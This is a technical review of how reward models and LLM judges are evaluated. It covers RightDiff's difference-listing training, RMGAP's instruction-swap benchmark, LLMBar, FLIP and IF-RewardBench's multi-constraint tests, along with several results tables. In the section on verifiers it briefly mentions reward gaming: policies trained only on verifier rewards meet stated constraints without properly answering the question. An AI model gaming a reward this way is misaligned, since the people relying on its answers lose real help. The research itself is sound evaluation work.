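A judge that writes out its reasons may still choose by length and then give other reasons for its choice. *RightDiff* tries to prevent this by training the judge to first list the differences between the two responses. The judge marks each difference as material, such as a factual error or a broken requirement, or immaterial, such as unrequested length. It turns the material differences into criteria, compares the responses on each one and then gives its verdict.

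A larger language model carried out these steps separately to produce training examples. It was given the prompt and the list of differences when it wrote the criteria, but not the responses, so it could not tailor the criteria to a response it already favoured. The researchers kept an example only if the final verdict agreed with the original preference label.

The second stage of training is reinforcement learning with a reward that has two factors:

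reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × (sum of match scores / number of reference differences)

The reference differences and their criteria come from the larger model's examples. Another language model scores each of the judge's claims from 0 to 1 on how well it matches a reference item. If there are four reference items and the judge matches two of them exactly, its reward is 0.5 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Listing dozens of differences doesn't help, because only as many claims count as there are reference items. A vague claim can't get credit for several items, because each claim can match only one.

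The researchers compared this reward with simpler ones, using the same 8-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the share of spurious verdicts, meaning verdicts that are correct but lack the reasons given in the reference.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Spurious verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% |
| Then reward for the verdict alone | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% |
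| Then verdict and differences, added | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2% |
| Then verdict and differences, multiplied | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% |

Rewarding the verdict alone raised the RewardBench score and lowered the RM-Bench score. A developer who looked only at RewardBench would have seen an improvement, although the judge had become worse at telling content from style. The full method scored 4.3 points higher on RM-Bench than this version. The fall in spurious verdicts is weaker evidence, because the training reward uses the same kind of reference.

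*RightDiff* claims the best results on both RewardBench and RM-Bench, but in its own comparison, its RewardBench score of 86.1 is below the 90.4 of ArmoRM, a scalar model. Its RM-Bench score of 76.1 is the highest in that comparison, but below those of the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 models and Gnani's judge, all of which are larger.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, supervise the individual judgements with a second model, which is given the two responses and a single criterion and picks the better response on that criterion alone. The judge earns a reward for agreeing with the second model. Because the second model isn't given the judge's final verdict, the judge can't earn this reward just by repeating its overall preference on every criterion.

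Their judge scores 75.7 on RM-Bench. They also found that rewarding only the final verdict made the intermediate judgements worse. On HelpSteer3, a set of human-labelled preference pairs, verdict accuracy rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, while accuracy on single criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. With the added supervision, the figures were 76.7% and 65.8%. This agrees with the result in *RightDiff* but does not independently confirm it, because the two papers share several authors and use the same sources of training data.

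### Changes to scalar models

Other researchers have tried to make scalar models more sensitive without having them write anything. A scalar model usually computes its score from its representation of the last token, which may contain little information about an error in the middle of the answer. Miao and colleagues add layers that refine the representations, then combine three summaries of them: one from the last token, one averaged over the whole response, and one that gives more weight to some tokens than others.

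With Qwen3-8B as the base model, this raises the RM-Bench average from 67.3 to 71.1 and the Hard score from 34.8 to 43.0, compared with reading the last token. But simply averaging over the tokens reaches 43.6 on Hard, so the more elaborate design brings no further gain there. With Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller model, the average rises from 58.0 to 59.8 while the Hard score falls from 34.7 to 21.1. The average improves only because Easy and Normal rise by more than Hard falls. This version depends more on style, which a developer looking only at the average would miss.

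Another approach gives each response separate scores for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Liu and colleagues examined these scores in Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. Correctness scores should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones at any length, but they were clearly so only in Safety. In Math and Code, the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) suggests that noise in the verbosity scores can also outweigh a small difference in correctness. Two answers in the same style should get equal verbosity scores, which would cancel in the margin, but in practice the scores differ slightly.

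### Do the gains hold outside the benchmark?

The evidence is limited. Chen, Li and colleagues show that RM-R1's gains extend to a second benchmark, but their main experiments did not use the judge to train a policy. In *RightDiff*, accuracy also rises on HelpSteer3, from 74.5% to 77.7%, but some of the training data comes from HelpSteer3.

*RightDiff* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by DPO on preferences from different reward models and measured how often its answers beat another model's. The average of three such win rates was 48.7% with preferences from the paper's own judge and 47.1% with those from a Skywork scalar model. The 1.6-point gain is small, and a win rate measures general quality, so it can't show whether the trained policy made fewer small errors. Liu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between RM-Bench scores and the performance of trained policies (0.55, p = 0.07).

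Raj and colleagues used Gnani's judge to train a policy, which gained 13.2 points on a coding benchmark and 8.8 on a test of general knowledge. But on tasks that call for a short phrase copied from a passage, the policy began to put the phrase in a full sentence. Its scores for overlap with the expected answer fell by 24 to 38 points, although its answers contained the right phrase about as often as before. RM-Bench's Hard comparisons test whether a judge rejects a longer answer that contains an error, but not whether it penalises a correct answer for being longer than the task allows.

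## Do reward models change their choice when the instruction changes?

Reward models usually change their choice when the new instruction is about something else, but they do so much less reliably when it calls for a different kind of answer to the same question. *RMGAP*, a 2026 benchmark, covers this second case. The best of the 24 reward models tested chooses correctly in 70% of comparisons, while a model that ignored the instruction would score 50%.

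### Two prompts and two responses

One RMGAP item is about the meaning of "armed robbery". In one prompt, someone preparing legal documents needs a precise, objective definition. In another, someone has to explain the crime to teenagers at a safety workshop. The responses include a formal two-sentence definition and a long, chatty explanation in which someone waves a gun around in a bank. A reward model should prefer the formal response for the legal prompt and the chatty one for the workshop prompt.

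If x1 is the legal prompt, x2 the workshop prompt, y1 the formal response and y2 the chatty one, a single number shows how far the change of instruction moves the margin:

D = [r(x1, y1) − r(x1, y2)] − [r(x2, y1) − r(x2, y2)]

Each bracket is the formal response's score minus the chatty response's score under the same prompt, so the constant that depends on the prompt cancels. The scores below are invented.

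| Reward model | Legal prompt: formal, chatty | Workshop prompt: formal, chatty | Margins | D | Right choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction | 2.0, 1.0 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1.0, −1.0 | 2.0 | Both |
| Ignores the instruction | 1.0, 1.8 | 1.0, 1.8 | −0.8, −0.8 | 0 | Workshop only |
| Follows it too weakly | 1.2, 1.8 | 0.4, 2.0 | −0.6, −1.6 | 1.0 | Workshop only |

A model that ignores the instruction has the same margin under both prompts, so D = 0. Unless the scores tie, it picks the same response twice, and exactly one of those choices is right. Its accuracy over complete swaps is therefore 50%, whichever response it scores higher.

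A positive D does not guarantee that the model chooses correctly under both instructions, as the last row shows. Let b be the average of the two margins, which is −1.1 in that row. The margins are then b + D/2 and b − D/2, and both choices are correct only if D/2 is larger than the absolute value of b. Here D/2 is 0.5, so the model's general bias toward the chatty answer outweighs the effect of the instruction. A tester who recorded only the choices could not tell this model from one unaffected by the instruction.

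### Attractive answers to a neighbouring instruction

An earlier benchmark, LLMBar, runs one half of the swap. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, collected 419 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other does not. In the 134 Neighbor pairs, the wrong response answers a similar instruction from the same dataset. They chose the most similar instruction below a set similarity limit, so that an answer to it would rarely suit the original instruction too.

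The correct response in each pair came from a small model, LLaMA-7B, answering the original instruction. The wrong response came from a stronger model or a person, so it often reads better even though it answers a different instruction. The researchers had four judges based on ChatGPT compare each pair in both orders, dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right, and checked the remaining pairs by hand. ChatGPT later scored below 50% on the pairs built this way, but that was likely because the filter had removed the pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right.

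GPT-4's results are more informative because it was not used in the filtering. As a judge, it chose correctly in 93.5% of LLMBar's 100 ordinary pairs but in only 64.2% of the Neighbor pairs.

| What GPT-4 received or wrote before judging | Accuracy on Neighbor |
|---|---|
| Only a request to pick the better response | 64.2% |
| General rules, such as putting the instruction before polish | 78.7% |
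| The rules and its own list of criteria for this instruction | 83.2% |
| The rules, the criteria and its own answer for reference | 85.4% |

A few general rules raised GPT-4's accuracy by more than 14 points, so it could evidently already recognise many of the wrong responses but had given too much weight to something else. In terms of the swap, b was too large, while D was probably well above zero. The criteria also helped, which suggests that a judge does better when it works out what the prompt requires before comparing the responses.

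Starling-RM-34B chose correctly on only 31.3% of the Neighbor pairs in Chat Hard. A reward model that ignored the instruction and favoured polished writing could score that low, because each pair in LLMBar is tested under only one of the two instructions. If each pair were also tested under the neighbouring instruction, such a model would get most of the added comparisons right, and its overall accuracy would be 50%.

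The Focus subset of RewardBench 2 applies LLMBar's idea to newer responses. Scores vary widely between scalar models: Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured 97% for URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B and 51% for Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM. Skywork V2 scores 98.4%, so the best scalar models have nearly solved this version of the problem.

### Four styles for one question

RMGAP has 1,097 items covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each item has four responses to the same underlying question, so a model cannot succeed by rejecting off-topic answers. Each response has its own tailored prompt and two paraphrases of it, for a total of 4,388 responses and 13,164 prompts.

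The researchers started with 3,371 ordinary prompts from existing test sets. For each prompt, they chose four style profiles, each setting formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure to one of five levels. Seven language models wrote the responses. In a separate call, one of these models compared the four responses and wrote a request for each that would make it the best answer. Each request describes a situation, such as the safety workshop, without naming the style.

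Two language models reviewed the responses and prompts, and GPT-5.1 settled their disagreements. The researchers checked the maths answers and ran the code, so a reward model should not be able to choose between responses by spotting a wrong result. They also inspected a random 20% of the items themselves.

Each item has four responses and four prompts, with each prompt tailored to a different response. A scorer that ignores the prompt ranks the same response highest under all four prompts and is right under one of them, so its best-of-four accuracy is 25%. Under each prompt, the correct response is also compared with each of the other three, which gives twelve pairwise comparisons per item. Any two responses are compared twice, once under each one's own prompt, and the correct choice is different each time. The scorer makes the same choice both times, so it gets six of the twelve comparisons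 right, or 50%.

| Model | How it scores | Pairwise | Best of four | Ranking consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the prompt (calculated) | Any fixed ranking | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| Random (calculated) | A new ranking each time | 50 | 25 | 0.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 69.97 | 49.16 | 57.95 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Ranks all four together | 69.77 | 49.27 | 16.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ranks all four together | 67.83 | 46.75 | 10.08 |
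| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Probability of answering "YES" | 66.81 | 43.82 | 34.58 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Rates each from 1 to 10 | 58.08 | 34.61 | 40.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Rates each from 1 to 10 | 52.51 | 29.15 | 42.26 |

A scalar model with 8 billion parameters has the highest pairwise score, and a judge with 235 billion has the highest best-of-four score, but the two score almost the same on both measures. The scalar model's pairwise accuracy of 70% means it gets both halves of a swap right in 40% to 70% of cases. The figure is 40% if it never gets both halves wrong (40% + 60%/2 = 70%), and 70% if it never gets just one half right.

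Model size matters less here than how a judge scores responses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reaches 66.81% accuracy when its score is the probability that it would answer "YES" when asked whether a response is good, but only 43.77% when it writes a rating from 1 to 10. *RMGAP* counts ties as errors, and whole-number ratings often tie, so an accuracy below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that the judge prefers the wrong response. It may have detected a difference too small to change the rating.

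A reward model ranks four responses consistently if it keeps them in the same order under all three wordings of a prompt. High consistency alone doesn't show that a model judges responses well, since a model that ignores the prompt would score 100%. The two DPO models in the comparison pick the better response in only about 55% of pairs, but their consistency scores of 56% and 59% are close to Skywork's 57.95%.

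Judges that rank all four responses together score at most 16.34% on consistency, partly because the measure is strict. A judge that picks the right response all three times still fails if it reorders the three wrong ones, which have no correct order. The researchers also shuffled the responses before each ranking, so some of the changes in ranking may come from the new order rather than the new wording.

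In both Focus and RMGAP, a model chooses one of four responses. Random guessing would score 25% on each, so their scores are easier to compare than most.

| Scalar model | Focus | RMGAP, best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 | 46.6 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 97 | 45.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 96 | 49.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 51 | 39.3 |

On Focus, the three leading models reject almost every answer to a different question, but on RMGAP they miss the best style for the request more than half the time. Their lead over the Tulu model also falls from at least 45 points on Focus to 10 or less on RMGAP, so a developer can't infer one ability from the other.

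However, not all of RMGAP's low scores count as failures. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and real users may express their preferences differently. Many of the prompts only imply a style, so the label depends on a judgement about what the user would like. Reviewers scored how well each prompt favoured its intended response, but the minimum score applied to the average of an item's four prompts, so one ambiguous prompt could pass if the other three were clear. The highest score a careful human reader could reach is therefore probably below 100%, though we don't know by how much.

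RMGAP also deliberately chooses styles that are far apart. It numbers the levels of each quality from 1 to 5, adds up the differences between two profiles and requires a total of at least 8 out of a possible 20. The two robbery responses differ by 4 levels in formality, 4 in conciseness, 2 in technicality, 4 in objectivity and 3 in structure, for a total of 17. RMGAP does not test changes as small as making a letter slightly less formal, and reward models might do worse on them.

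### Moving a response to another prompt

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski offer evidence that reward models' scores depend strongly on the prompt. They scored human-rated responses from HelpSteer2, a public dataset, both under their original prompts and under substitutes. If a model's scores depend on the prompt, a response should score highest under its original prompt. The table gives the range across six scalar models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the first three rows also include a model with 0.6 billion. The drops are in standard deviations of each model's original scores.

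| Substitute prompts | Original prompt scores highest | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| Four random prompts | 88–99% | 1.1–3.7 |
| Four prompts with similar words or meaning | 88–98% | 1.2–3.4 |
| Three related tasks | 94–97% | 1.1–2.6 |
| A broader question that includes the original | 90–95% | 0.7–1.2 |
| A narrower question within the original | 69–79% | 0.7–1.3 |

Guessing would be correct 20% of the time against four substitutes and 25% against three, so the models do very well on random, similar and related prompts. Paraphrasing the original prompt changes the score by only 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average. A related task lowers the score by roughly eight to fifteen times that amount.

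The results for narrower questions are much weaker, especially if each response was paired with only one such question, since guessing would then give 50%. But a full answer to a question often answers a narrower one too, so its score should not always fall when the narrower question replaces the original. Narrower questions are the substitutes closest to a subtle change in the instruction, but the right score is also hardest to determine for them.

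Because the test compares scores across prompts, a reward model could also pass by giving every response a higher score under the original prompt. The researchers checked for this by replacing each response with the same stock reply, which thanks the user for the question and promises to help. This reply scored higher under the original prompt than under any of the four random ones only 19% to 21% of the time, no better than guessing. For two of the seven models, the original prompt did somewhat better against the related tasks, at 43% and 47%, so part of those models' apparent sensitivity comes from the prompts themselves.

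A small formatting mistake in the input can make a reward model appear to ignore the prompt almost entirely. Chat models expect a special marker at the end of a response. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed it, the average score drop under random prompts shrank from 3.16 to 0.51 standard deviations for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and by at least 1.4 standard deviations for three other models. Testers should therefore check the formatting before concluding that a reward model ignores its instructions.

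These results do not contradict RMGAP's. An answer about armed robbery is useless when moved to a prompt about pancakes, so even a reward model that strongly favors some style should score it lower there. In RMGAP, all four responses stay on topic under every prompt. The instruction changes only which response fits best, and this difference in fit has to outweigh the model's usual preference to change its choice.

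### Better choices within a prompt, worse selection across prompts

A reward model can change its choice correctly when the instruction changes and still be a poor filter for training data, because filtering compares scores across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the model that was most accurate at ranking responses to the same prompt selected worse data across prompts.

They trained small reward models to reproduce human ratings of helpfulness from 0 to 4. The error for a group of responses to one prompt has two parts:

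average squared error = spread of the errors around their mean + (mean score − mean rating)²

Suppose two responses have ratings of 3 and 1, and the model scores them 5 and 3. It ranks them correctly and gets the gap right, so the spread is 0. But both scores are 2 too high, so the other part is 4. Training only on the spread would not correct this.

The researchers trained three versions of Qwen3-1.7B on the same data and with the same settings. They kept both parts of the error in one version, shuffled the mean ratings between prompts in another, and left out the mean in the third. They then pooled the responses to 1,123 new prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores.

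| Target for each prompt's mean score | Pairwise accuracy within prompts | Average rating of the responses kept |
|---|---|---|
| The correct mean rating | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Another prompt's mean rating | 74.7% | 3.23 |
| None | 76.1% | 3.23 |

Random selection would give 2.85, and choosing by the human ratings would give 3.81. The version without a target for the mean is slightly more accurate within prompts, so a developer who chose the filter by pairwise accuracy would have picked it, but it selects responses rated 0.12 points lower. The same pattern appears with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and the version with the correct means did better in all five training runs at each size.

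Released reward models' scores also contain useful information about the prompt, even when the models learned only from pairs. The researchers removed this information by subtracting the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points across six models. Pairwise training does not determine the constant added to every score for a prompt, but in practice the constant isn't arbitrary. Some prompts in this dataset had better responses than others, and the models' raw scores partly reflected that.

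### The part of a score that ignores the prompt

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, divide a reward into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related part, which depends on how the two fit together. With the constant for each prompt added, we can write a simple version of the split as:

r(x, y) = c(x) + f(y) + h(x, y)

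Here f(y) is the response's general appeal and h(x, y) is its fit to this prompt. The term c(x) cancels in the margin between two responses, and f(y) also cancels in the contrast D, so D depends only on h. A scorer made up of only c(x) and f(y) therefore always has D = 0, even if its scores vary greatly from prompt to prompt.

A tester can estimate f(y) by removing each prompt's constant from a response's scores and averaging the results over several prompts. In the invented example of the model that follows the instruction too weakly, the chatty response scores 1.1 higher than the formal one on average over the two prompts, which is the prompt-free preference. Changing the instruction moves the margin by only 0.5 in either direction from that average.

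Ordinary training can make f(y) too strong. If the chosen responses in the training data are mostly longer or tidier, a reward model can predict many of the labels without the prompt. Once f(y) alone gives the chosen response a margin of 2, the pair's gradient on the scores is only 0.12 in size, so that pair does little to train h.

Complete swaps in the training data would prevent this. Suppose f(y) favours one response by 2. The training penalty is 0.13 under the prompt for which that response is right and 2.13 under the other, an average of 1.13. The lowest average penalty possible with f(y) alone is 0.69, when the margin is 0. The model has to use the prompt to get below that.

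A prompt-free preference is sometimes justified. A response full of spelling mistakes is worse under almost any prompt, so f(y) should be lower for it. But f(y) is a problem when it decides a comparison that should depend on the instruction.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski give some idea of how large the two parts are in real models. They replaced every prompt with a generic instruction such as "Please respond." and checked whether six models' scores still agreed with the human ratings. With the original prompt, a HelpSteer response that people rated one standard deviation above the others for that prompt scored 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations higher, depending on the model. With the generic instruction, the difference ranged from −0.19 to 0.21, and three of the models scored the responses that people had rated lower slightly higher.

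On HelpSteer2, the figure under the generic instruction was positive for all six models, between 0.07 and 0.23, but lower than under the real prompts. These models therefore need the prompt for much of their accuracy. However, the generic instruction is an unusual input and could affect the scores in other ways.

The researchers also estimated the parts directly from scores under real, substitute and generic prompts. Whether a response was paired with its own prompt mattered 4 to 18 times as much as which response it was. That estimate mostly reflects gross mismatches, such as an answer paired with an unrelated question. It does not show that h would outweigh f for two answers to the same question, and the RMGAP results suggest that it often would not. A tester could check this by calculating b and D from the scores on RMGAP's items.

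### Inferring the instruction from the response

A method called FLIP is built to remove most of the reward that doesn't depend on the prompt. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) give a small language model only the response and ask it to infer the instruction that most plausibly produced it. A program then sets the reward by how similar the inferred instruction is to the real one, so good writing raises the reward only if it helps the model infer the instruction.

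The similarity is a measure called F1, which combines the share of inferred words that appear in the real instruction with the share of real words that the model recovered. It is equivalent to:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the real instruction + words in the inferred instruction)

Suppose the real instruction is "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence", which has nine words. From a suitable answer, the model might infer "Explain why the sky is blue". All six of those words are in the real instruction, so the reward is 12/15 = 0.80. From an answer about sunsets, it might infer "Explain why sunsets are red". Only two of those five words match, so the answer gets a lower reward of 4/14, or about 0.29, however elegant it is.

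Wang and colleagues tested FLIP with 13 models of 8 billion parameters or fewer on four subsets of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%. They compared the results with those from the same models used as ordinary judges.

| Subset | Rates each response | Ranks all four together | FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 19.5 | 27.3 | 59.6 |
| Factuality | 16.4 | 19.5 | 27.9 |
| Math | 21.2 | 19.1 | 27.2 |
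| Precise Instruction Following | 12.2 | 18.0 | 23.3 |

FLIP more than doubles the best judging score on Focus, where the wrong responses answer a different prompt. On Factuality and Math, it is only slightly better than guessing. This makes sense because a false explanation of the sky's colour suggests the same instruction as a true one. Wang and colleagues report that FLIP outperforms judging by an average of 79.6%, but that is a relative gain over very low scores, and FLIP averages 34.5% on the four subsets.

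FLIP's advantage is that it needs no preference data and works with very small models, scoring 50.7% on Focus even with a 270-million-parameter model. Developers who can use a trained scalar model have better options. With Qwen3-8B, FLIP reaches 72.2% on Focus, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model of about the same size, reaches 96%.

FLIP also becomes less sensitive as two instructions become more alike. If the model recovered both instructions perfectly, the contrast D would be 2 × (1 − s), where s is the similarity between them. For unrelated instructions, s is near 0 and D is near 2. The two instructions about the sky, one ending "in one sentence" and the other "in three sentences", share seven of their nine words, so s is 0.78 and D is only 0.44.

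In practice, the model doesn't recover the instruction perfectly and can easily miss small requirements. A model that reads a three-sentence answer may also infer "Explain why the sky is blue", so the answer gets the same 0.80 as before even though it is two sentences too long. FLIP's average is worse than guessing only on the Precise Instruction Following subset, which consists of prompts with explicit requirements of this kind.

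## Can reward models check explicit requirements such as length and format?

Most reward models are poor at checking explicit requirements such as length and format. Scalar reward models often miss violations. The strongest language models catch many violations when given a checklist, but still miss some that people find. Verifiers are reliable for any requirement that a program can test, but a policy trained only on their rewards tends to meet the requirements without properly answering the question.

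### A violation of one letter

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue and adds "answer without the letter u". One response avoids the letter. Another is identical except that it has "sunlight" where the first has "light", so it breaks the constraint but is just as accurate and fluent. A scalar reward model can rank the two correctly only if that one word lowers the score.

Language models process text as tokens, so "sunlight" may be a single token whose spelling the model must have learned separately. The training labels may not help much, because few annotators search a long answer for one letter. The response that follows the rule may also read slightly worse because it can't use "blue" or "because", so a reward model that favours natural prose could prefer the response that breaks the rule.

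A word limit is also difficult to check because the reward model has to count the words. A response can break the limit even when every word in it is fine.

### One constraint per prompt

Malik and colleagues test whether reward models can check explicit requirements in the Precise Instruction Following subset of RewardBench 2. They took questions people had asked chatbots and added a constraint from IFBench, which tests how well language models obey such constraints. One of the 160 prompts asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The wrong responses give much the same Greek etymology as the correct one but leave some sentences without an emoji.

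Each item combines one response that meets the constraint with three that don't, as determined by verifiers. Malik and colleagues took all four from the same language model to keep their general quality similar, because it is unclear whether a poor answer that complies should beat a good one that doesn't. They left out constraints that badly damage the answer, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. They also checked by hand that complying had not otherwise made the correct response worse.

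At release, they reported that leading models scored below 40% on the subset, where guessing gives 25%. Making the reward model larger did not improve scores on it. They trained two reward models on the same preference data, starting from the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 Instruct. The larger one scored 7 points higher on Factuality but 2.5 points lower on Precise Instruction Following, a difference of four prompts.

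Scores have since risen. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score in the table, with Gemini-3-Flash as the judge. The last column uses the earlier notice-or-guess estimate.

| Model | Kind | Score | Differences noticed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 41.9 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4 | General language model | 41.9 | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General language model | 61.9 | 49% |
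| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 66.3 | 55% |
| Hybrid reward | Judge, checklist and verifiers | 71.0 | 61% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General language model | 79.4 | 73% |

With only 160 prompts, these scores have a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the hybrid reward's lead over Skywork V2 could be chance. Gemini-3-Flash's lead over Skywork V2 is more convincing, even though the two scores come from different papers. Wen and colleagues measured Skywork V2 at 64.4, only three prompts below the figure in the table.

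### Several constraints and a preference graph

Real instructions often contain several constraints, and many of these are harder to define than an emoji. Wen and colleagues released IF-RewardBench in March 2026 to test judges on such instructions. Its 842 instructions average 5.4 constraints each. They include 393 single requests, 202 requests that come at the end of longer conversations, and 247 with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that takes priority over the user's.

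For each instruction, one of 16 language models wrote eight responses. Verifiers checked some of the constraints. For the rest, two annotators independently judged whether each response met each constraint. They agreed 92% of the time, and a third person settled disagreements.

The researchers then used these labels to compare the responses. They counted one response as better than another only if it met every constraint that the other met and at least one more. Here is an invented example with three constraints:

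| Response | Under 100 words | No bullet points | Formal tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Met | Met | Met |
| B | Met | Met | Broken |
| C | Broken | Broken | Met |

Response A is better than responses B and C. B meets more constraints than C, but the benchmark ranks neither above the other because C meets a constraint that B breaks. This avoids having to decide how much tone matters compared with length. Wen and colleagues represent these comparisons as a preference graph, in which each response is a point and each preference is an arrow.

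Annotators also removed doubtful preferences, such as those where the response with more violations was better written. They kept 71.2%, which left 6,011 responses and 9,145 preferences. The better response is the longer one in 49% of these pairs, so always choosing the longer response would be no better than chance.

Wen and colleagues tested 22 judges, each in one or two ways. With a checklist, the judge decides whether a response meets each constraint, and the response's score is the share of constraints it meets. Without one, a language model compares the responses in pairs, while a scalar model scores each response. Kendall's correlation measures how well the judge's ranking fits the graph. It is 1 if the judge gets every preference right, 0 if it gets as many wrong as right, and −1 if it gets them all wrong.

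| Judge | Ranking with checklist | Ranking without | Finding violations (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | – | 0.744 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.609 | – | 0.681 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.519 | 0.456 | 0.628 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 | 0.531 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 | 0.496 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.285 | 0.129 | 0.336 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.133 | – |
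| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B | – | 0.052 | – |

Skywork V2 does best among the eight dedicated reward models, but its correlation of 0.133 corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of only about 57% if there are no ties. Applying the same notice-or-guess estimate to its score on the Precise Instruction Following subset would give about 78%. The ability to check a single, clearly defined constraint evidently doesn't carry over to instructions with five constraints of different kinds. RM-R1 did well on RM-Bench, but here it is barely better than guessing.

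The judges' main weakness is approving constraints that the response has broken. The F1 score in the last column combines the share of reported violations that are real with the share of real violations that the judge reports. Responses met 74.6% of the constraints overall, so a judge that approved everything would have an F1 of about 0.85 for met constraints and 0 for violations. Qwen-3-32B's F1 of 0.853 for met constraints is therefore almost no evidence that it can check constraints. People score only 0.744 on violations, so some of the labels must be debatable.

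None of these judges is newer than late 2025, and today's strongest models may do better.

### Which constraints judges miss

Judges do best on constraints about numbers and format, such as a poem of 15 lines or an answer in JSON, a structured data format. They do worst on constraints about style and situation, such as writing in the manner of magical realism or answering as Churchill near the end of the Second World War. The gap between judges and people is also widest for these two types, which a program can't check.

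Judges also find constraints harder to check when they apply to separate tasks in a sequence or depend on a condition, such as "describe the painting in English if it contains an animal, and otherwise in Chinese". They do worse as the number of constraints grows and in conversations of four or more turns. Responses from stronger language models are also harder to rank, probably because they are better and differ less from one another. Judging should therefore get harder as policies improve.

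Without a checklist, most judges score lower on instructions with a system prompt than on single requests. Much of the difference comes from 50 instructions taken from a benchmark in which the system prompt and the user often conflict, although Wen and colleagues take it as a sign that system prompts are harder. In one of the 50, the system prompt requires a single sentence in double quotation marks, while the user asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The response that follows the system prompt is labelled as better, but GPT-5-mini and GLM-4.6 chose the other.

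On these 50 instructions, DeepSeek-V3.2's correlation is −0.474 and Skywork V2's is −0.489. Excluding them raises DeepSeek-V3.2's average correlation on system prompts from 0.208 to about 0.38, close to its 0.397 on single requests, and Skywork V2's from 0.039 to about 0.17, slightly above its 0.153 on single requests. A judge that ignored the constraints would have a correlation near 0, so the strongly negative values suggest that these judges can distinguish the responses but give priority to the wrong instruction.

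### Verifiers, checklists and reasoning

A verifier is the best way to check a requirement about the letter "u". A one-line program can find every "u", uses almost no compute and always gives the same result. A correct set of verifiers would score 100% on the Precise Instruction Following subset, because verifiers determined its labels.

Few constraints are this simple. Wen and colleagues give two examples that code alone can't check reliably. If a prompt requires ten titles of at most eight words each, a program must first work out which parts of the response are titles. If it requires bold type on every adjective that expresses a feeling, a program can find the bold type but can't reliably tell which adjectives express feelings.

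A developer can instead ask a model about each constraint separately. LMUnit takes this approach by scoring a response against a written test. Its 72-billion-parameter version scores 54.4 on the Precise Instruction Following subset, higher than INF-ORM but lower than Skywork V2. Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.081 for LMUnit, but they tested it only without a checklist, so their result doesn't measure how well it checks one constraint at a time.

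Their experiments with two general language models help separate the effect of a checklist from that of reasoning. These models judged the whole checklist in one pass, giving a separate verdict on each constraint.

| Method | Qwen-3-32B | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No checklist, no extended reasoning | 0.106 | 0.253 |
| No checklist, reasons first | 0.129 | 0.270 |
| Checklist, no extended reasoning | 0.253 | 0.284 |
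| Checklist, reasons first | 0.285 | 0.422 |
| Checklist, reasons first, majority of five verdicts | 0.296 | 0.484 |

For Qwen-3-32B, most of the gain comes from the checklist. For GLM-4.6, the checklist and the reasoning each add little alone, but together they raise the correlation from 0.253 to 0.422. A majority vote over five judgements helps GLM-4.6 further but uses five times the compute.

These results probably overstate how well the checklist works, because people had corrected every checklist in the benchmark. In normal use, a language model would have to extract the constraints from the prompt and might miss some.

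A checklist is also less useful for picking the best response. Wen and colleagues had judges choose among eight responses to each of 300 new instructions, then measured the share of constraints the chosen responses met. GLM-4.6's choices met 81.7% of the constraints with a checklist and 83.7% without one, even though GLM-4.6 ranks responses much worse without a checklist. Eight of the twelve language models tested both ways chose better without the checklist.

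Ties are a likely reason. With five constraints, a response can get only six scores, so several responses often share the top score. The researchers averaged over these tied responses. A developer could use the checklist first and then compare the tied responses directly.

### Compliance without an answer

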